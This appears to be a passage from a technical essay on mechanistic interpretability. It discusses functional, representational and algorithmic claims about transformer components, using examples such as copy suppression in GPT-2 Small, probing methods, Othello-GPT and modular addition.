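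Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gives the standard account of the third. A part has a function relative to an explanation of what the larger system can do. The part must be able to perform the function, and the explanation must succeed partly by appealing to that ability. A heart both pumps and thumps, but pumping is its function in an explanation of how blood carries oxygen around the body, because that explanation appeals to the pumping and not to the thumping.

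A functional claim about a network needs to meet only the first condition. *Implementational Mode* cites Cummins as a source for this level, but its definition leaves out the part's role in the larger system. By that definition, a rule relating the heart's contractions to the sound they make would also count as a functional claim. Cummins would call making that sound a capacity rather than a function, and notes that something can be capable of pumping without ever functioning as a pump.

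His account also explains why a part can have a function even if ablating it has little effect. A person's left kidney removes waste from the blood, although the right one could do so alone. Similarly, GPT-2 Small's name-copying heads copy names, although other heads can compensate if those heads are ablated.

Cummins adds that such explanations are more valuable when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in kind. Saying that GPT-2 Small prefers "Mary" because head 9.9 prefers "Mary" would explain very little. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, disputes Cummins's definition even for biology, arguing that explanations of how bodies and brains operate rely on two other notions of function, one of them tied to what is normal for the part.

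### Copy suppression in head 10.7

At the end of the example sentence, head 10.7 attends to "Mary", as head 9.9 does, but lowers the logit of "Mary" instead of raising it, which looks like a mistake on this task alone. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the head on ordinary web text and found that, more generally, if earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's logit.

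In the example "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next word, because words often recur. This prediction shapes the head's query at "and" so that it matches the key of the earlier "love", and the head attends there. The head then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

McDougall and colleagues first checked each half of the rule against the weights. For the writing half, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to a single token, and repeated this for every token in the vocabulary. In 84.7% of cases, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. The exceptions included many common words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a token more than a tenth of its attention, the figure was 78.2%. For the attention half, they built a query from a single predicted token and compared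 it with the keys of all tokens. The same token's key was the best match 95.7% of the time.

They then looked at the 5% of predictions that the head affected most. In 80% of the cases they sampled from these, an earlier token was among the model's top ten predictions, the head attended strongly to that token, and the token's logit was among the ten that fell most.

Their version of the replacement test filters the head's output. At each point in the text, the filter keeps what the head writes from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next. From each of these contributions, it keeps only the part that lowers the token's own logit. The score is

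share explained = 1 − (change with the filter / change with the head ablated)

where "change" is the average KL divergence from the normal output probabilities, which is zero if nothing has changed. The filtered head preserved 76.9% of the effect. Filtering only the attention half preserved 95.2%, and filtering only the writing half 81.1%, so most of what the rule misses is in what the head writes. One thing it misses is related words. After attending to "prisons", for example, the head may lower "prison" most.

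Other ways of measuring the share give quite different answers:

| Test | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Filter, scored by change in output probabilities | 76.9% |
| Filter, scored by average change in loss | 82% |
| Filter, scored by size of the change in loss, up or down | 45% |
| Attention recalculated from the predicted token alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and a learned adjustment for each token | 61% |

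Helpful and harmful changes can cancel in the second row but not in the third. The last two rows test something the filter takes for granted. The filter keeps the head's own attention weights, so it cannot show whether the rule predicts how strongly the head attends. McDougall and colleagues say that they don't explain exactly when, or how much, the head suppresses. They also found that the filter's steps preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, which makes 76.9% less striking than it would be against a baseline of zero. The evidence is good that the head mainly suppresses repeated predictions, but nobody has a formula that could fully stand in for it. (*Implementational Mode* uses the same head as its worked example, with a simpler formula, but gives no source for its figures.)

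The head's effect on the whole model is a separate finding. Without the head's direct effect on the output, GPT-2 Small goes from slightly too confident in its predictions to slightly too cautious. This may not be why the head formed. The researchers leave that question open but offer three theories, one of which is that it formed during training to correct crude copying by earlier layers. Cummins likewise argues that what a heart does for the body doesn't explain how it came to be there.

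### Role names as hypotheses

Researchers called head 10.7 a "negative name mover" for its behavior on the name task. On repeated sequences of random tokens it would count as an "anti-induction head", because it lowers the token that an induction head would raise. Copy suppression seems to account for both behaviors. A role name is therefore a hypothesis, and it often describes the test sentences as much as the head.

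Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested the role of a set of heads before naming it. Early in training, Pythia models temporarily prefer the repeated name, and at its worst the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly in only 31.7% of sentences. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that seemed to cause this and replaced their outputs with averages, which raised the logit difference by 0.80. This showed that the heads were harmful, but they might have been favouring "John" without reading the name. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the values the heads read at the first "John" with the values for another name. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name, and on that evidence they call them copying heads.

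They also traced the head that most suppresses the repeated name in the trained model back through training. During the early period, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of that name, so the label for its role would have been wrong then.

Heads with the same name can also follow different rules. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a "copy-suppressing" head that works in parallel with the copying head and so cannot receive its output, whereas head 10.7 depends on predictions made in earlier layers. Two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small differ more subtly. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took passages in which at least two consecutive tokens repeated, then changed them so that only the last token did. Head 5.1's attention to the token an induction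 head should copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's attention to it was still 0.43.

### Parts with several functions

Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small do at least two different things. They listed the ten features that each head contributes to most, and found all ten closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. Even those 14 may have rarer roles that don't show up in their top ten features.

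Head 10.2 seemed both to copy digits from earlier in a text and to complete web addresses. In a test of this case that did not use features, ablating the head did more damage on each task than ablating any other head in its layer. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that can promote the next item in a sequence, an acronym, an earlier token, or a number larger than an earlier one.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating a head that does different things on different kinds of text disrupts unrelated functions at once. A good claim about such a head gives a separate rule for each kind of text and says when each rule applies.

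How many functions a head has depends partly on how broadly a researcher describes them. The features of head 5.10 all promote words that suit the surrounding topic, but some of the topics are unrelated. Kissane and colleagues counted the head as having several roles, and say that it could also count as one general "context" head. The broader description is simpler, but researchers can predict less from it because it leaves out which topics the head responds to.

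Researchers also disagree about whether heads become more specialised as models grow. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* says that heads seem to take on more functions in larger models. Hayes and colleagues found that their programs fit larger models better, which they suggest is a sign that heads become more specialised. But their scores cover only attention, and a head could attend predictably while writing different things in different contexts.

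### Reading a feature's role from its weights

A sparse autoencoder's feature also has two halves. Its encoder direction determines what activates it, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the residual stream. A label based on top-activating examples describes only what activates the feature, and more text cannot settle what the decoder direction does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) notes that natural prompts reveal a model's output only for the variation in activations that they happen to contain. If two features were always active together, no amount of text would show which of them raised the probability of an answer, but ablating one could.

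Some researchers therefore start from the weights. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) estimates, without running the model, how strongly each head carries out a given operation. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, do something similar for features. They compare a feature's encoder direction with the model's token vectors to find which input tokens should activate the feature. They then pass its decoder direction through the model's output matrix to find which tokens it should promote, and through the next layer's query and key matrices to find how it should change attention.

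In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of features promote a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "freeze" and "cold". The share depends on the researchers' cutoffs, ranging in the larger model from 10% with strict cutoffs to 50% with loose ones. Features divide more clearly by depth in Llama-3.1-8B, where those in early layers recognise input tokens and those in late layers promote output tokens.

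To test the predictions, Liu and Deng ablated features that had passed and measured the logit of the token each should promote most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for other features active at the same point. This supports the reading of the weights, but some of the gap may come from making a larger edit, because they matched the lengths of the decoder directions but not how active the features were, and they used prompts on which the feature under test was at its peak.

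Other features seem to mainly affect where the model attends. Liu and Deng selected features whose weights suggested they would focus a particular head in the next layer on a few targets. In each layer tested, ablating one of these features changed that head's attention by a median of at least 43 times as much as ablating a matched feature. These ablations test only the effects of a feature's output, so the predictions about which input tokens activate it still need to be checked against real text.

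## Representational claims: what information is encoded and in what form

A representational claim is about what a component's activations stand for, whereas a functional claim can be true regardless of what they stand for. Mechanistic Validity's *Representational Mode* requires a representational claim to specify a content (the variable), a format (how the activations encode it) and a location (the layer, token or component). Its example of a bad claim is "The model represents the indirect object", which names a variable but no format or location. The earlier claim that head 8.6 encodes the position of the first "John" in its output at the final "to" lacks only the format.

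### Directions that separate two values

The simplest format is a direction in activation space. Let h be an activation vector and u a direction of length 1. Multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives u·h, which measures how far h lies along u. A variable with two values has a linear encoding if

u·m₁ − u·m₀ > τ

where m₁ and m₀ are the average activations for the two values and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses.

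Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, and the variable is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The average activation is (2, 1) for singular subjects and (5, 5) for plural ones. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), these averages lie at 2 and 7, a gap of 5. Whether this gap is large depends on how much individual sentences vary, which the formula leaves out. If each group is normally distributed along this direction with a standard deviation of 1, a cut-off at 4.5 sorts 99.4% of sentences correctly. With a standard deviation of 10, it sorts only about 60% correctly.

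Some variables have no such direction. Suppose each of the two numbers in an activation is 1 or −1, equally often, and the variable is whether they match. They match in (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the gap between their averages is zero in every direction. The activations still determine the variable exactly, because the product of the two numbers is 1 when they match and −1 when they don't.

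The format matters because almost any early stage of processing contains a great deal of information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the signals leaving the eye, which carry enough information to identify an object but need much more processing before anything can use that information. Researchers often treat a linear encoding as the sign of a usable format, because a single neuron can plausibly read it by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no pretrained large language model that uses a variable with a nonlinear encoding, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do have such encodings.

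### What a probe's accuracy shows

A linear probe learns directions of this kind from labelled examples. A high score may reflect what the activations encode, but the probe could also have learned the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a verb. No fact about language predicts these labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

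| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it could also memorise almost any labelling. Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of layers. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to recognise there.

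*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control task because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises labels. Since the two tasks require different abilities, subtracting the control score from the real score does not cleanly remove the part of the real score that comes from memorising.

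Researchers also disagree about whether a powerful probe is a problem at all. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses a result from information theory:

information in the activations ≥ H − L

Here H is the uncertainty about the variable before seeing the activations, and L is the probe's average loss, both in bits. If singular and plural are equally common, H is 1 bit, and a loss of 0.3 bits means the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the variable. A stronger probe lowers the loss and brings the estimate closer to the true amount. The strongest available probe is therefore best for finding out only whether the information is present. A weak probe is better for finding out whether the next component could easily read it.

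The control also has to test for the specific shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better than this control, so position alone does not explain their scores.

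### Information the network does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that a variable is available. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data that made one property useless for the task. In one version, every sentence was in the past tense. They trained probes to read tense from the networks' activations on other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after the past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training on the same number of examples.

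Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. In a separate comparison, tense could be predicted from the same type of network with 82.5% accuracy when it started with those vectors and 61.4% when it started with random ones, where guessing gives 50%. These were small networks of a kind that transformers have since replaced, but the result shows that a network can encode a property its task never required.

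In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses the information it encodes by removing some of it from the last layer. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always choosing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it had done about 94% of the time before the deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

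| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify phrase boundaries far better than chance, but removing this information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage done by removal. That is a small sample, and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 for the ends of phrases to 738 for grammatical relations between words.

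The harmless removals are better evidence than the harmful ones. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that the procedure deletes information besides its target, so the loss of that other information may explain some of the damage from removing parts of speech. Williams and colleagues cite Harding's argument that the procedure cannot distinguish the proposed content from a confounding one. But if removing phrase boundaries does no harm even when other information is deleted too, BERT did not need the linear information about them at that point. The 2025 paper favours two more precise methods. Mean projection removes only one direction per label, and LEACE provably removes all linear information about a property.

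"Unused" applies only to the layer and task tested. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. For the results in the table, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When they hid that word, removing boundary information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends, so BERT may use this information slightly when it has to rely on context.

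Neuroscientists face the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

### Swapping one variable between inputs

Removing information shows that a network needs something. An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction about what it needs. The researcher sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input and checks whether the output changes to match. If the variable lies along direction u, and h and h′ are the activations for the two inputs, the new activation is

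h_new = h + (u·h′ − u·h)u

In the two-dimensional example, suppose "The cat" gives (2, 1) and "The cats" gives (1, 8). Their positions along u = (0.6, 0.8) are 2 and 7, so the swap adds 5u to the first activation and produces (5, 5). This changes the position along u and leaves the component at right angles to u unchanged. Copying the whole activation would instead have given (1, 8).

If u encodes number and the network uses it, the network should now continue "The cat" with "sit" instead of "sits", while still treating the sentence as about a cat. The score is the share of pairs in which the output changes as expected. Mechanistic Validity calls for the same test with random directions and on an untrained network, to show how high the score can be without any real encoding.

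Researchers who don't know u in advance can search for a direction whose swaps produce the expected outputs. The more freedom the search has, the weaker the evidence a success provides. This becomes a serious problem when the claim is about a whole procedure.

### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that such a swap can succeed even if the network doesn't use the chosen direction. For example, a network might turn an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The first number carries the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output depends on the input only through the third.

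A swap can also be made along a direction that combines the first and second numbers in equal parts. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (−1, 0, −1) for an input of −1. Replacing the first input's value along this direction with the second's subtracts 1 from each of the first two numbers, giving (0, −1, 1). The output is then 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, which is what the network produces for an input of −1. The direction therefore passes perfectly by the score above, although the third number still encodes the original input. The swap works because it uses the difference in the first number, which the output does not depend on, to activate a normally inactive pathway through the second.

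Makelov and colleagues reported cases of this in the name task and in factual recall, and suggested that it could help explain why edits sometimes change a fact in places where tracing does not locate it. One check is to split the direction into the part that later weights can read and the part they can't, then swap only the readable part. In the example, the readable part is the second number, which is 0 for both inputs, so the swap has no effect.

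Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because explanations that most researchers would accept also meet it. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The size of the unread part does seem a poor test by itself. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the layer's output. Nearly any direction fitted to those neurons will lie partly in those dimensions.

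The swap left the network in a state, (0, −1, 1), that no input produces. A successful swap is therefore weak evidence for a direction that a researcher found by searching for successful swaps. It is stronger evidence for a direction found another way, such as by training a probe. A number that is always 0 cannot help a probe predict anything, so there is no reason for the probe's direction to include it.

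### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test of these ideas in *Emergent World Representations*, where they trained a small transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The colour of a disc can therefore depend on many earlier moves.

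Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. It learned to predict a legal next move without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the rate was only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised sequences of moves.

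They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the random network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe may have computed the board itself. The comparison with the random network is partial evidence against this, because the same kind of probe couldn't work out the board from that network's activations. But the trained network might only store the list of moves in a form that makes it easier for the probe to compute the board.

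Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the model used the board. They adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later compared this method with a simpler one. Without an edit, the model's predictions had an average of 2.72 errors relative to the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. Li and colleagues' method reduced the average to 0.12.

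Nanda and colleagues arrived at the simpler method by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. A linear probe for these labels was right 99.6% of the time, while a linear probe for black and white was never right more than 75% of the time. Adding the matching direction to the residual stream at every layer changed a disc's owner with an average of 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors.

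This is the earlier problem of two numbers that may or may not match. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "yours" and White is to move. A direction for "mine" therefore corresponds to black on half of the turns and white on the other half, so the two cancel across turns. A probe with a hidden layer can combine ownership with whose turn it is, which would explain why it could recover the colours. Li and colleagues had correctly identified the information encoded, but it looked nonlinear because they described it in terms of black and white.

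These directions came from probes rather than a search for effective edits, so a dormant pathway is less likely to explain their success. The model also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board with that disc unflipped.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines the probes by comparing them with a baseline that predicts the board only from where players placed discs, without working out any flips. It scores each probe by how much of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy the probe covers. If the baseline were 80% accurate, a probe with 98.4% accuracy would cover 92% of the gap. The linear probe for black and white did worse than the baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" covered 92% of the gap.

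### Whether the board amounts to a world model

Li and colleagues use "world model" to mean an understandable model of the process that produced the training sequences. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen, and found that they encoded the board in very similar ways. The paper describes this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model. The similarity makes the finding more general, but it doesn't show whether each model uses its encoding.

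*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that the model first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues' results fit this less well towards the end of a game. They compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the model's predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the board filled up.

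They suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Even then, editing the encoded board changed the predictions, with an average of 0.11 errors. There is therefore strong evidence that the model encodes the board and uses it, but weaker evidence that it always works out its moves from a complete board. Results from a game with 64 squares and fixed rules also provide little evidence about how well a model trained on ordinary text tracks the world.

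### What philosophers require of a representation

Williams and colleagues note that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a direction, and for what it stands for, such as a curve in an image. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. They also ask what makes a vehicle have one content instead of another, or any content at all.

Harding proposes three conditions for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The second condition rules out a variable that a probe can read but the network does not use. To test it, Harding would reduce the information about the property available to every plausible probe, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and see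 whether performance drops. The test is demanding because the same activation carries information about many other properties.

The third condition, that a representation can be wrong, matters because researchers want to explain mistakes as well as successes. Harding imagines BERT judging "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the reason, changing the encoding from verb to noun should correct the judgement. Othello-GPT meets all three conditions. Its activations carry information about the board, its predictions depend on that information, and editing the activations to misrepresent the board makes it predict the wrong moves for the real game.

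*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps versions of the first two conditions but rejects the third. It argues that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself, so a test for representation doesn't need it. The paper also aims for a general account that does not depend on the choice of task.

On Nicholas Shea's account, which Harding summarises, a component represents a property if it carries information about that property and this helps explain how the system performs a function that learning or selection has stabilised. Predicting legal moves is such a function for Othello-GPT, and the information it carries about the board helps explain how it succeeds. A variable that plays no part in any such function is not a representation, even if a probe can easily read it.

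Researchers in other fields use different standards for calling something a representation. Baker and colleagues describe three levels of usage without endorsing any of them. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, hold that calling brain activity a representation implies that later neurons use it.

| Account | What a representation requires | Does a decodable but unused variable count? |
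|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, level 1 | Information about something | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues, level 2 | Information that the system could use | Yes, if it is relevant or easy to read |
| Baker and colleagues, level 3 | An effect on later processing or behaviour | No |
| Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen | Use by later neurons that contributes to behaviour | No |
| Harding | Information, use and possible misrepresentation | No |
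| Shea | Information that helps explain a stabilised function | No |
| Mechanistic Validity | Decodability above a baseline, with use as a stronger claim | Yes, but inconsistently |

Mechanistic Validity accepts a decodable variable as a weaker kind of representational claim, but on the same page it warns against confusing "decodable" with "encoded". It would also downgrade a claim to a functional or statistical one if the causal test failed. Writing "a probe can read tense here" or "the network uses tense here" avoids the ambiguity because each sentence makes clear what evidence it needs.

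The stricter accounts still leave some cases open. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiment, tense was useless for the final task, but most of the information about it came from word vectors trained earlier for another purpose. If tense helped with that purpose, it may have been a representation in Shea's sense before the new training began. Harding raises the same difficulty for current language models, which are trained in several stages with different goals, so researchers must first decide which function they are trying to explain.

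## Algorithmic claims: what procedure is carried out

Othello-GPT encodes which discs are "mine", but that representational claim does not explain how the model works out a disc's owner from the moves, as an algorithmic claim must. Mechanistic Validity's *Algorithmic Mode* requires an algorithmic claim to state what operation each step performs, what it produces and how that result reaches the next step. Researchers must also show that the whole procedure is enough to produce the behaviour. The description should be exact enough for a programmer to turn into working code.

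### Why a list of parts is not a procedure

The site gives an example of a failed algorithmic claim: "Duplicate-token heads fire, then S-inhibition heads fire, then name-mover heads fire." This lists three groups of heads in GPT-2 Small in layer order. Every transformer runs its layers in order, so the sequence doesn't show what method the model uses. The site's corrected version states what each group does: the early heads mark the repeated name, the middle heads read the mark and lower that name's logit, and the late heads copy the remaining name. This version is specific enough to be proved wrong, and it conflicts with the account of Wang and colleagues, in which the middle heads change where the name-copying heads attend.

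For sufficiency, the site relies on the usual faithfulness test, which doesn't show what the parts are doing. Testing the description requires running it and comparing it with the network at each step. For example, a network that adds 2, 3 and 4 outputs 9 in either order, but its intermediate value is 5 if it adds the first two numbers first and 7 if it adds the last two first.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use "behavioural faithfulness" for an explanation whose outputs match the network's, and "explanatory faithfulness" for one whose intermediate values also match at each layer.

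### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known algorithmic claim concerns modular addition, which gives the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number P. On a clock, for example, P is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for P = 113. The transformer memorised these sums quickly but began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

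The researchers worked out its procedure from the weights. The network first places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a goes at the angle wa, where w is 360k/P degrees, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Its attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

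Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) for several frequencies w. Each cosine reaches its peak of 1 at the right answer.

A small case shows why it needs more than one frequency. Let P be 5, and add 3 and 4, so the right answer is 2. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 72°, which puts 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The first identity gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°, the angle of 2. The scores are:

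| Candidate answer | Wave with k = 1 | Wave with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

Each wave alone gives some wrong answers a positive score, but only 2, the correct answer, gets a positive score from both. With P = 113 and one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so a little noise could put it ahead of the correct one. The trained network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

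Nanda and colleagues tested each part of this account. The matrix that turns the MLP neurons' activity into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits seriously worsened the model's performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

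Finding the procedure also helped the researchers explain the delay in learning. They measured how well the network did with and without the five frequencies, and found that the procedure formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. The network suddenly improved on new sums afterwards, as it lost what it had memorised.

Mechanistic Validity overstates the result when it gives this work its highest verdict and states that no variance is left unexplained. The five waves explain 95% of the variance in the logits, and 79 neurons did not meet the standard for a good fit. The site also argues that wave-like weights effectively rule out other explanations, but networks with such weights can use a different procedure to add.

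### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with P = 59 and named the procedure above the Clock. The Clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies values computed from some tokens by weights computed from others. The researchers also trained a network whose attention weights were fixed and equal, so its attention could only add the two numbers' vectors. This network still placed the numbers on circles and learned the task, using a procedure they call the Pizza.

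The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which usually lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network has to identify the line. It does this by doubling the midpoint's angle, which makes opposite directions the same. Doubling an angle normally requires multiplication too, but absolute values, which an MLP layer can easily compute, come close:

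|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The resulting score for each candidate is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the centre. For P = 5 and k = 1, three pairs whose answer is 2 give the following:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 72° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 4 | 252° | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
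| 0 and 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The Pizza algorithm should therefore be less accurate when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network to a single circle, it answered only 32.8% of sums correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it reached 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The Clock network reached 100% with three circles.

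Two further tests distinguish the procedures. The Pizza procedure uses only the sum of the vectors for a and b, so a small change to either vector should affect the logits in the same way. The effects of such changes had a cosine similarity of 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network. The researchers also tested both formulas on the Pizza network after isolating one circle. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75%. The formula for the wrong procedure can therefore fit quite well, so the ablations in Nanda and colleagues' study are more persuasive than the 95% fit alone.

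When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between fixed and normal, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither procedure. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% had number vectors that met the researchers' strict standard for a circle. With two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless that paper uses a looser standard.

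In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They relate it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds that the shapes formed by different networks' activations are closely related, and argues that their logits tend to share a shape.

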